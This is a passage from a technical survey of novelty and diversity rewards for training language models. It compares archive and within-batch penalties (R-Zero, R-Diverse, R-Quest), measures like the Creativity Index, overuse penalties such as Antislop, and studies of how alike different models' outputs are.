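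Suppose a question has a similarity of 0.95 to one old question and an average similarity of 0.40 to all of them. It loses 0.225 for the first and 0.075 for the second, or 0.30 in total. A question with the same average but a maximum similarity of 0.60 loses 0.125. Since the reward for ideal difficulty is 0.5, a close copy can still earn some reward, but a new question of the same difficulty earns more.

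The program adds questions to the memory only at the end of a round, so the memory penalty does not discourage copies within the round. *R-Diverse* therefore keeps R-Zero's penalty for repetition within the batch and gives both penalties a weight of 1.

Both also measure similarity differently. A coding model turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and a second model embeds the program. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and motorcycles then look nearly identical, although they share few words. Even with the extra models, a round took about 6 hours, compared with 7.5 for R-Zero, partly because comparing embeddings is faster than comparing wording and partly because of unrelated changes to the training program.

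The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| | Before training | R-Zero, 3 rounds | R-Zero, 5 rounds | *R-Diverse*, 3 rounds | *R-Diverse*, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

After three rounds, *R-Diverse* led R-Zero by 1.6 points on the smaller model and 0.7 on the larger. Most of its final lead on the smaller model came from R-Zero's collapse in the next two rounds.

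*R-Diverse* also uses the memory for *replay*, which fills 30% of the solver's training data with old questions so that the solver does not forget how to answer them. Replay is not a novelty reward and does not affect the questioner's score, but its effect is easy to mistake for that of the archive. An ablation on the smaller model separates the two effects.

| | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
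| With the memory penalty | 52.6 | 51.2 |
| Without the memory penalty | 49.9 | 49.6 |

The memory penalty adds 2.7 points with replay and 1.6 without it. Replay adds 1.4 points with the penalty but only 0.3 without it, which makes sense if the penalty keeps moving the questions away from what the solver has already learned. Removing only the maximum term lowers the score by 2.0 points, removing only the mean term lowers it by about as much, and reverting to the old similarity measure lowers it by 2.1. The ablation gives one score per configuration, with no spread across repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

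### A second team finds a smaller advantage

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt *R-Diverse* from its published description and compared it with R-Zero. With the same 4-billion-parameter model and each method's best checkpoint from five rounds, *R-Diverse* scored 49.8 and R-Zero 49.1. The original *R-Diverse* study had reported a 3.5-point lead over R-Zero's three-round score. With a smaller model from the Llama family, *R-Diverse* scored 28.6 and R-Zero 28.3.

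A missing detail in the rebuilt version could explain part of the difference. The two teams' tests also gave the untrained 4-billion-parameter model different scores, 42.6 in the first study and 46.2 in the second. And comparing best checkpoints hides any later collapse, which the archive is supposed to prevent. Even so, the second study gives little reason to expect an archive to raise a model's best score by much.

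Li, Huang and colleagues also looked at repetition within a single round. They had GPT-5.6 Sol sort 200 of R-Zero's training questions per round into types. The five most common types made up 17% of the sample in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's penalty missed this because it split questions of one type into many clusters. The largest type in the fifth round was spread over 22 clusters. If a type fills 22% of a batch and splits evenly into 22 clusters, the penalty on each question is 0.01 instead of 0.22.

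Their own method, R-Quest, has no archive. It compares each question with eight others drawn at random from the same batch and uses a frozen copy of the starting model to check whether any is a variation of the same exercise. A single match removes the question's reward. If a share *p* of the batch is of the same type as the question, its chance of passing is about $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% when *p* is 10% and 6% when *p* is 30%. The five most common types made up only 24% of questions in the fifth round.

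R-Quest reached 51.9 in its tenth round, while R-Zero had fallen to 34.6, well below the untrained model. But R-Quest also trains the solver to reject flawed questions, such as those with contradictory conditions, and penalizes the questioner for writing them. This check for flawed questions mattered more than novelty for keeping the gains. Performance collapsed in the later rounds without it, whereas removing the novelty check caused a gentler decline that stayed above the untrained model. In R-Zero, the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5% in five rounds, so repetition was only part of the problem.

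R-Quest shows that accuracy can hold up for ten rounds without an archive, so a developer who wants a stronger solver may need only a good comparison within the batch. The share of the five most common types measures concentration within a round, so it does not show whether old questions came back in later rounds. A developer who keeps the questions from every round, for example to build a question bank, therefore has a stronger reason to add an archive.

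### When past experience should count

Research on game-playing agents offers a more general account of when a long memory helps. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compares a lifetime bonus, based on everything an agent has seen in training, with a bonus that starts afresh in each episode (one attempt at the game). The agent had to cross a series of rooms to reach a goal, and novelty depended on its position on the map. A score near 1 means the agent reliably reached the goal.

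| Number of different maps | Lifetime bonus | Per-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

An agent should remember where it has been when it explores a single map, but the same memory is misleading across many maps. A corner that was empty on one map may hold the goal on the next, and the agent no longer earns a lifetime bonus for going there.

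The per-episode bonus can also fail when a map has many corridors, only one of which leads to a reward, and the agent has time to explore only one per episode. Every corridor then earns the same per-episode bonus, so the agent has no reason to try a different one next time. In a test with a single map of this kind, the lifetime bonus scored 0.96 and the per-episode bonus 0.10.

Which bonus works better depends on the features used to measure novelty as well as the number of maps. When Henaff and colleagues based novelty on the game's text messages instead of positions, the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 with unlimited maps and the per-episode bonus scored 0.59. A message such as "The door opens!" means progress on any map. A lifetime bonus therefore suits features that have similar value everywhere, while a per-episode bonus suits features whose value depends on the situation.

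The results do not transfer directly, because an episode is one attempt by one agent, whereas a group contains several independent responses. They do suggest what a shared archive should store. The number 12 may be wrong for one mathematics problem and right for the next, so a shared archive of final answers would discourage correct answers because they had been common for other problems. Song and colleagues avoid this by keeping separate counts for each question, which is like exploring a single map. A shared archive of heroes' names or exercise types would not have this problem.

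*Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) disputes the common explanation that archives work by preventing a search from returning to areas it has already explored. The paper describes a test in which the possible behaviors lay along a spiral, and straight-line distance made the outer edge look more novel than it was. Without an archive, the search got stuck at that edge. With an unlimited archive, it moved outward and then back toward the center, in swings that gradually died down, and eventually covered the whole spiral.

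The archive helped because it filled up with outer points, which made the neglected center novel by comparison and drew the search back. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small for a complete return, and reliable success required more than 1,000. These sizes come from a toy problem with 30 candidates per generation, so they shouldn't be treated as targets for language models. Salehi and colleagues had treated a return to old behavior as a failure in their earlier work on the four-legged robot. The later study adds that returning can be useful, because some discoveries require repeated visits to the same region.

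R-Quest provides some evidence for this in language models. When Li, Huang and colleagues compared each question with 16 others instead of eight, the share of fourth-round questions belonging to the five most common types fell from 30.0% to 16.8%. But mathematics scores were lower throughout. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the stricter check rejected harder variants of familiar exercises, which the solver still needed.

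### Using both terms

A developer can start with the group term alone. It is meant to keep the current policy varied, so it is enough when users will only sample from the finished model and the model already produces every kind of answer they want. The archive term, which is meant to provide coverage over time, is worth adding when the policy keeps trying the same wrong answers or when the developer will keep outputs from throughout training.

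Both terms need a small weight compared with the main reward. Song and colleagues apply weights of 0.1 and 0.2 to advantages whose standard deviation within a group is 1, and Lin and colleagues cap their count bonus at a similarly low value. *R-Diverse* uses a weight of 1 but subtracts only the part of a similarity that exceeds a threshold.

Group and archive terms with equal weights do not have equal effects. Subtracting the group mean weakens the group term's penalty for matches, but it leaves the archive term intact if the program updates the archive after scoring the group. Applying the 7/3 multiplier from Gao and colleagues to the group term alone restores the intended balance in groups of eight. If the program instead adds the penalty to the advantage after subtracting the mean, as Song and colleagues do, the penalty keeps half its strength, so the multiplier is 2.

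The balance between the group penalty and the archive bonus also shifts during training. For the time-metaphor policy in groups of eight, the expected penalty for matches is 0.61 for a river and 0.02 for a loom, a difference of 0.59. The archive bonuses differ by 0.19. If all the counts in the archive grow a hundredfold, that difference shrinks to 0.019, while the group penalty stays just as strong for a policy that still prefers rivers. Limiting the archive, or dividing the archive bonus by its recent standard deviation, keeps the bonus from fading.

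On 16 game tasks, Henaff and colleagues compared adding the terms with multiplying them. Adding a lifetime bonus to a per-episode bonus gave no meaningful improvement over the per-episode bonus alone, but multiplying them gave a large improvement for two of the three lifetime bonuses tested. They attribute this to the lifetime bonus shrinking until it has little effect on the sum. In a product, it still affects which options get a larger total bonus, however small it becomes.

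For language models, a developer could multiply a response's archive bonus by the share of its siblings that differ from it. Eight copies of the least-used metaphor would all score zero. Eight different answers that the model had already given many times would score low, and a new answer would score higher. The product handles both of Song and colleagues' counterexamples, but no one has yet compared it with a sum in language model training. Its weights are also harder to correct, because it has the same form as DARLING's reward. No single multiplier undoes the effect of subtracting the group mean from a reward of that form, so the product would need a method such as Team-GRPO.

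Two curves show which term is missing: the average number of different answers in a group, and the total number of different answers per prompt since training began.

| Different answers per group | Total different answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Still rising | Group term missing or too weak |
| Steady | Flat | Archive term missing or too weak |
| Falling | Flat | Both too weak |

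The total also flattens when the model has found every plausible answer, so it needs a baseline, such as Song and colleagues' comparison with the untrained model, sampled equally often. If the untrained model keeps finding new answers after the trained one has stopped, training has narrowed the search. For open-ended writing, where almost every response is new in some detail, the share of responses that match earlier ones is more useful than a total. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed-size random sample of old responses keeps that share from rising just because the archive has grown.

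The check for matches should not use the same similarity measure as the reward. In R-Zero, repetition appeared to be falling when measured by the system's own penalty, while the questions were becoming more alike. A third curve, the share of responses that are valid or good enough to use, helps avoid adding more novelty pressure when the problem is quality.

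## Measuring against human-written text

A reward and a penalty that both use human writing as the reference set can have opposite effects on a model's choice of names. Novelists rarely name their heroes Elara, so a reward for differing from human text encourages the model to use the name, while a penalty for using names more often than people do discourages it. A third approach trains the model on human answers that differ from most other human answers to the same prompt.

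### The Creativity Index

The best-known measure of distance from human text is the Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. It estimates how much of a text someone could assemble from phrases already on the web. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words. The *L-uniqueness* of a text $x$, written $\mathrm{uniq}(x, L)$, is the share of its words that do not belong to any run of *L* or more words found in the corpus. The index adds up this share over a range of lengths:

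$$\text{Creativity Index}(x) = \sum_{L} \mathrm{uniq}(x, L)$$

The sum needs an upper limit, because uniqueness stays at 1 once *L* exceeds the longest match.

Suppose the corpus contains the first six words of the ten-word sentence "Time is a river that flows backwards through the kitchen" in order, but no other run of five or more words from it. At lengths 5 and 6, six of the ten words are covered, so uniqueness is 0.4. From length 7 upward, no words are covered, so uniqueness is 1. Summed over lengths 5 to 10, the index is 4.8 out of a possible 6.

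Lu and colleagues used RedPajama, a corpus of 900 million web documents, as the reference. They had language models continue novels, poems and speeches from an opening sentence, and compared the results with published human work. The human work scored higher on their index, by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. Prompts such as "be bold and creative" made no significant difference to ChatGPT's score. Models tuned on human preferences scored 30% lower than their untuned versions. This drop shrank to 9% when close paraphrases also counted as matches, so the tuning seems to have affected wording more than content.

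### What a distance reward would teach

Lu and colleagues use the index to evaluate models and to detect machine-written text. It would be fast enough to compute as a training reward, since their search needs at most two lookups per word and exact lookups take milliseconds, but it would be easy to exploit. In the example, replacing "river" with "heron" breaks every matching run and raises the index from 4.8 to 6 without improving the sentence. In a longer text, a perfect score requires only one sufficiently odd word in every five.

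A model can also earn the reward by paraphrasing. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, point out that n-gram measures treat a reworded copy as new. A model could keep the plot of a famous story, change the phrasing and receive the full reward.

Sampling experiments suggest that rewarding a policy only for unseen n-grams could lower quality. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the temperature of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.5 to 2.0, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. The share of unseen n-grams kept rising, but beyond some point quality fell. Padmakumar and colleagues score a response by the harmonic mean of its originality *o* and quality *q*, $2oq/(o+q)$, rather than by unseen n-grams alone. A response with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas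 an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

The time metaphor shows where a distance reward leads even when every answer is sensible. Suppose that each answer earns $-\ln h(a)$, where $h(a)$ is its share among human writers. The river and the thief each earn 0.92, the ocean 1.90 and the loom 3.00. A fixed corpus gives a fixed reward, so the closed form for a KL-penalized policy applies directly:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{h(a)^{1/\beta}}$$

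| | River | Thief | Ocean | Loom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Human writers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Distance reward, β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Distance reward, β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Distance reward, β near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At β = 1, the result looks like healthy variety. With a weaker KL penalty, the loom dominates the outputs because people use it least and its reward never falls, whereas an archive bonus would fall.

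The reward also fails to correct the model's most obvious habit, overusing rivers. People use rivers and thieves equally often, so both get the same reward, and the policy still produces rivers 3.5 times as often as thieves at every β. Thieves, which the model already uses half as often as people do, become even rarer.

### What professional writers thought of novel phrases

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against using n-gram novelty to measure creativity. Twenty-six professional writers closely read passages of about 400 words. Half of the 100 passages in the main study came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and two OLMo models wrote the other half from summaries of the human passages. The writers judged whether each marked expression made sense on its own, fitted its context and was original. An expression counted as creative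 only if it met all three criteria. The main study and a small follow-up on newer models produced 8,618 annotations.

Saakyan and colleagues measured n-gram novelty by how improbable each word was, given the longest run of preceding words that appears in the model's training corpus. Judges rated expressions in the top quartile for novelty as not creative about 91% of the time. Creative expressions could also use familiar phrases, and about a quarter of them scored below average for novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing a narrator's emotional absence.

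In text from the OLMo models, an increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty lowered the odds that an expression fitted its context by about 16% for the older 7-billion-parameter model and about 38% for the newer 32-billion-parameter one. The human passages showed no such relationship. Rewarding the OLMo models for rarer phrases would probably have produced more phrases that did not fit their context.

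The 91% figure is high partly because writers marked only about 7% of expressions as original, so most of any large group would fail the test, however well the measure ranked them. Each increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty still nearly doubled the odds that a writer judged an expression creative. The measure also identifies copied passages, which a reader or a reward model might rate highly without detecting the copying.

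This supports a narrower use, as a check on copying with a limit on how much it can add to the reward. Davydov and colleagues offer a way to set that limit. They find the passages in the training corpus closest in meaning to a response, then divide the similarity by the median similarity for human texts outside the corpus. A score of 1 means that the response is about as close to existing text as new human writing is. A developer could penalize scores above 1 and give no reward for scores below it. Nonsense would no longer be rewarded for being unlike existing text, but it would also avoid the penalty, so the quality requirement still has to exclude it. The search also needs a lot of storage, with the embeddings and indexes for two small model families taking about 20 terabytes.

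### Penalizing only what the model overuses

Overuse is a comparison of two rates. For an answer or phrase *a*, the *overuse ratio* is

$$\rho(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)}$$

The starting policy has ratios of 1.75 for the river, 0.50 for the thief, 0.53 for the ocean and 0.40 for the loom. If the reward penalizes an answer only when its ratio exceeds 1, it penalizes only the river at first. Suppose the river's probability falls to its human share of 0.40 and the other answers divide the remainder in their existing proportions. The thief rises to 0.40, the ocean to 0.16 and the loom to 0.04. The ocean is now slightly overused and receives a small penalty. This continues until no answer exceeds its human share. Since both sets of shares sum to 1, no answer can then be below its human share either, so the penalties stop exactly when the policy matches the human distribution.

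This works only if the penalty is updated as the policy changes. The human shares are fixed, but the numerator of the ratio changes at every step. If a developer calculates the ratios only once, training keeps penalizing the river for its earlier overuse even after it has dropped to 0.40, and can drive it toward zero.

A KL penalty stops the policy short of the human shares. In a two-sided version, each answer earns $-\ln \rho(a)$, so overused answers pay and underused ones gain. The best policy is then a weighted blend of the starting policy and the human one:

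$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto h(a)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

| | River | Thief | Ocean | Loom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overuse reward, β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Overuse reward, β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Overuse reward, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Weakening the KL penalty, which sends a distance reward to an extreme, brings this one closer to human writing.

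The overuse reward affects variety among responses to the same prompt when the developer measures shares separately for each prompt, as in Arabi and colleagues' target reward. The method below measures rates over a whole collection of stories, so its reward affects only repetition across prompts.

### Antislop

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) present the most developed version of the overuse idea in *Antislop*. They generate 2,000 stories from a model and calculate overuse ratios for its words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. The human rates for single words come from wordfreq, a software package of general word frequencies, and those for phrases come from Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the ratio was 85,513 for "Elara" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" (with small words removed). The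 overused words and phrases differ between model families, so each model needs its own list.

Paech and colleagues then have the model write again with a sampler that detects the listed patterns. When one appears, the sampler goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. This removes the patterns without training, but it cuts generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

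To make the change permanent, they turn each of these corrections into a training example. It consists of the text so far, the rejected token that began the pattern, and several plausible alternatives. If the story has reached "Princess", the rejected token might begin "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia" or "Freya". The training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), adjusts the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. For a rejected token *r*, an alternative *c* and a margin *m*, the main loss is

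$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,m - (y_c - y_r)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the two logits. A weight on this loss shrinks to zero as the alternative's lead approaches *m*. Two further terms hold the logits near their starting values, loosely for the tokens involved and tightly for all others.

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to favor the preferred item in each pair. A language model rated writing quality out of 100, and they measured lexical diversity relative to the original Gemma.

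| | Fewer listed patterns | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The weight that switches off the loss is essential. When the researchers effectively disabled it, the model removed 98% of the patterns, but its writing quality score fell to 19.6 and its output degenerated into repeated words. Results also varied between models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama was prone to repetition under this training, so the researchers changed only its output layer, which removed just 66% of the patterns.

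Antislop uses human rates to choose its targets but does not train the model to match them. Its default margin is 2, which makes an alternative about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token at that point in the text, whatever people would write there. If training cut every pattern's rate by 90%, the river's share in the example would fall from 0.70 to 0.07, far below its human share of 0.40. Elara would still appear about 8,500 times as often as in human text. A developer who wants human rates could measure the ratios again after each round and stop targeting patterns whose ratio has fallen to 1.

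The published settings fill the list of 2,000 patterns by fixed quotas, and 480 of the places go to words and phrases that never occur in the human sample. Absence from a small sample is weak evidence that people don't use a phrase, because a phrase that people write once in ten million words is missing from a sample of one million words about nine times in ten. The pipeline can run again to catch patterns the model starts to overuse, but these settings add nothing to the list in the second round. The reported reductions cover only the listed patterns, so they would miss a replacement like the Hemlocks that Mozo Quesada and colleagues found after banning common names.

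A newer method tries to match the whole distribution of the training texts. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026) shows that a model's output still differs measurably from its training texts after ordinary fine-tuning, and adds a training step to remove the difference. The step improved one measure of this difference by 49%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised creativity scores by 164% and coherence scores by 28%, and the model stopped overusing dashes and constructions such as "it's not X, it's Y".

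### Learning from unusual human answers

Novelty can also be measured against other human answers to the same prompt. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used stories from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. They paired stories written for the same idea and treated the one with more votes as the winner. They then trained models on these pairs with DPO, which they modified by multiplying each pair's loss by the winner's *deviation*, its average embedding distance from all the other human stories for that idea. The model therefore learns more from pairs whose winning story is unlike the rest.

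*Creative Preference Optimization*, by Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), extends this to more than 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as finding new uses for an object. It also multiplies the DPO loss, but by a weighted sum of up to four scores. Three of these scores involve some form of novelty, measured against different things.

| Score | What it measures | What it is compared with |
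|---|---|---|
| Deviation (Chung and colleagues) | Meaning or style of the winning human story | All other human stories for the prompt |
| Diversity (Ismayilzada and colleagues) | Meaning of the preferred human response | The other preferred human responses to the prompt |
| Novelty (Ismayilzada and colleagues) | How far apart in meaning the response's own words are | The same measure for the preferred responses to the prompt |
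| Surprise (Ismayilzada and colleagues) | How improbable the response is | The predictions of another model, Gemma 2 |

None of these scores depends on anything the model in training has written, so the researchers can compute them once, before training starts. A model that already overuses rivers gets no penalty for it, and the method can help only if human writers supplied good alternatives. The novelty score takes the absolute difference from the reference value, so a response with an unusually narrow vocabulary can score as highly as one with an unusually wide vocabulary.

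Chung and colleagues rescale the deviations so that the lowest for each prompt is 0 and the average is 1. Suppose 100 people answer the time-metaphor prompt in the invented human proportions, and the distance between two answers is 0 if they use the same image and 1 otherwise. Each ocean answer then gets a weight of about 4.5 and each loom answer 6.4, while all 80 river and thief answers get zero. Real embeddings would spread the stories out, so usually only the most typical one would get zero, but the example shows how strongly the rescaling can favor rare answers. When a prompt has only two stories, they are equally far from each other, so both get a weight of 1 and the method is identical to ordinary DPO. This happens for at least half of the prompts in the training data, because the median number of stories per prompt is two.

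Even so, the method increased variety. Chung and colleagues tested models on 1,000 new prompts, generating four stories for each. The stories from their best model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, varied in meaning almost as much as the human ones. Five of the researchers then compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had produced them.

| Judges preferred | For the best story | For variety |
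|---|---|---|
| The new method over GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| The new method over ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The comparison with ordinary DPO isolates the effect of the weights, and in that comparison only the difference in variety was statistically significant. Much of the lead over GPT-4o probably comes from the human stories themselves, since models trained on them without the weights were also more varied than commercial models. When the researchers allowed at most four stories per prompt, quality fell, perhaps because too many winners had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced the added variety.

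Ismayilzada and colleagues found similar gains. Most of their models beat ordinary DPO on novelty, diversity and surprise, and they set a new record for novelty on NoveltyBench. However, the model trained only to imitate human answers scored higher for quality on that benchmark. The team also noticed more unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that did not ask for them. Their data include tests of malevolent creativity, in which people invent harmful ideas, so a developer should filter the human answers for harmful content as well as originality.

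Stories can vary in meaning and still be similar in structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that the emotional arcs and openings of stories become more uniform even under training designed to preserve diversity.

### Choosing and cleaning the human text

Copied text looks new when its source is missing from the corpus. Lu and colleagues could not score GPT-4 fairly against RedPajama, because GPT-4's training data ran two years later and included private sources. They compared its output with text from other models of a similar age. But a famous human text, such as a novel, would score zero for novelty because copies of it appear widely on the web. For human texts, Lu and colleagues therefore removed every document that quoted or copied the text being tested.

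The choice of corpus can change scores considerably. When Padmakumar and colleagues scored the same reference solutions to practical puzzles against two large collections, 60% of the solutions' five-word runs were new compared with Dolma and 75% compared with the Pile, which is smaller. Lu and colleagues found that preference tuning lowers originality, but Padmakumar and colleagues found an increase in the one pair of models they could test. In poetry, the share of new five-word runs rose from 41% to 71%. They suspect the findings differ because they searched the models' own training data and not a general web corpus.

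Machine-written text inside the "human" corpus conceals overuse. Suppose a fraction *c* of the corpus comes from models that use a phrase at the same rate as the policy. A true ratio of ρ then appears as

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho}{1 - c + c\rho}$$

If the policy uses a phrase 1,000 times as often as people do, contamination of 1% reduces the measured ratio to 91, and contamination of 10% reduces it to about 10. The measured ratio cannot exceed $1/c$, where $c$ is the contaminated fraction of the reference text, however extreme the overuse. The simplest protection is to use text published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but words for anything more recent will then look overused. Contamination does less harm to a distance reward, because it makes typical machine phrases look common, which lowers their score.

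Words that are common in a genre can also look overused. Antislop compares word frequencies in stories with those in general text, and "stammered" has a ratio of 2,043 for Gemma. Part of that ratio must come from genre, because characters stammer far more often in fiction than in news or reference articles. A developer can estimate the effect of genre by calculating the same ratios for a set of human-written stories. If "stammered" has a ratio of 500 in those stories, Gemma uses it only about four times as often as human fiction writers do.

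Human-written text always reflects the particular people who wrote it. Lu and colleagues chose accomplished writers, and even among published books, classic literature scored 22% higher on their index than young adult fiction. Reddit users, *New Yorker* authors and people taking a creativity test would each give a model a different target. An overuse penalty imposes the habits of whichever group the developer picks, and Paech and colleagues warn that it could suppress legitimate dialects and minority styles. Their pipeline produces a readable list and lets the developer exempt words from it, so someone who knows the intended readers can check the list before training.

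## Measuring against other models' outputs

Many people ask more than one chatbot the same question, hoping for a second opinion, but this adds little if the chatbots tend to give the same answer. A developer can address this by rewarding a model for answers that other models seldom give. Whether the reward is worth building depends on how similar models are, and researchers disagree about that.

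### How alike are different models?

*Artificial Hivemind* makes the best-known case that different models' outputs are very alike. The study sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average cosine similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different developers, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. The study also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

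Schaeffer and colleagues object that these figures lack a fair comparison. The study compared them only with answers to different prompts, which it calls just a reference for the similarity scale. Answers to the same prompt that express different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models. The count of eight models has a similar problem. If all the models wrote identically, 50 random answers would come from about 22 of them, and nobody has measured the count for diverse writers.

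The study also had no human answers for comparison. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so models that use it often could be copying people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them, suspecting that a model had written most of them. They found that the original study's same-prompt pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But each of those pairs comes from a single model, so this is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble each other.

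The earlier study *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) has the human baseline that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks. The researchers gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. On the test that asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, the average distance was 0.74 between two people's answers and 0.46 between two models' answers. When the researchers kept only one-word uses, the distances were 0.85 for people and 0.71 for models, so part of the gap came from the form of the answers. A system prompt that demanded bold ideas and promised the model $200 raised the models' distance from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human figure. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

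*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) counts exact matches instead of using embeddings. Parikh sent 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 28 of the 96 requests, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses.

For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers people gave in an older psychology study. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. To check that the gap didn't come only from models repeating themselves, Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with full human data. The leading answer then received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The people were American undergraduates tested around 2004, who listed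 as many examples as they could, so the two procedures don't match exactly. The gap is still large, and it doesn't depend on any similarity threshold.

Qiu and colleagues add that models differ much more in how they write than in what they say. Their ratio *N* is 1 when another model's answer is as close to a model's answer as that model's own next attempt, and lower when the other model's answer is further away. It was 0.905 for embeddings, but only 0.505 and 0.341 for two measures of shared wording, and about 0.1 for the way answers open and close. In five families of open models released between 2024 and 2026, each model became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models moved further apart on 14 of 21.

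Current models agree on the most obvious answer more often than people do, but each has its own habits of wording and layout. How much they converge in longer writing is uncertain without a matched set of human texts. Rewarding a model for unusual wording would mostly reinforce the style it already has. A developer who wants different content should compare the images, plots or names that models choose.

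### Scoring against a frozen copy of the model

The simplest other model to compare with is a frozen copy of the one in training. The copy can assign a probability to any text, so the developer doesn't need to store a collection of outputs. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, build a reward called CoVO (Context-based score for Value and Originality) on this idea. For a prompt $z$ and a response $x$, the basic score is

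$$s = \underbrace{\log p(z \mid x)}_{\text{value}} \; \underbrace{-\,\log p(x \mid z)}_{\text{originality}}$$

where $p$ is the frozen copy's probability. The originality term is high when the copy would have been unlikely to write the response. The value term is high when the copy could easily guess the prompt from the response. A fresh metaphor about time can do well on both, whereas a random string of words is original but gives no clue to the prompt.

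Requests rarely follow their answers in the text language models are trained on, so the program appends a question such as "How would you describe this text?" to the response and then measures the probability of the prompt. It averages both terms over their tokens so that length has little effect. It also compares each token in the response with the token the copy rated most likely at that position. If the copy gave the chosen token a probability of 0.1 and the most likely token 0.6, the chosen token adds ln 6, or 1.79, to the originality total before averaging. A response made entirely of the copy's most likely tokens has an originality of zero.

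Franceschelli and Musolesi trained two models with GRPO on this reward alone, with and without a KL penalty of 0.05, and tested them on NoveltyBench.

| | Quality | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, before training | 3.90 | 4.31 |
| With CoVO | 3.89 | 8.71 |
| With CoVO and a KL penalty | 4.88 | 7.13 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, before training | 3.51 | 3.62 |
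| With CoVO | 3.91 | 4.52 |
| With CoVO and a KL penalty | 3.85 | 4.31 |

The quality score gives repeated answers a zero, so it should rise as a model repeats itself less. For Llama without the KL penalty, the number of distinct answers doubled but the quality score stayed flat, which means the distinct answers were worse on average. Adding the penalty lost some of the new variety but raised quality by one point. For Qwen, the penalty slightly reduced both scores.

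The penalty's benefit is clearer in poetry. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote poems in styles with fixed forms, its score for following the line rules fell from 0.36 to 0.08 with CoVO alone, but only to 0.30 when the penalty was added. Both versions also copied less, with the longest passage shared with a collection of about 84,000 public-domain poems falling from 149 tokens to 8 with CoVO alone and to 16 with the penalty.

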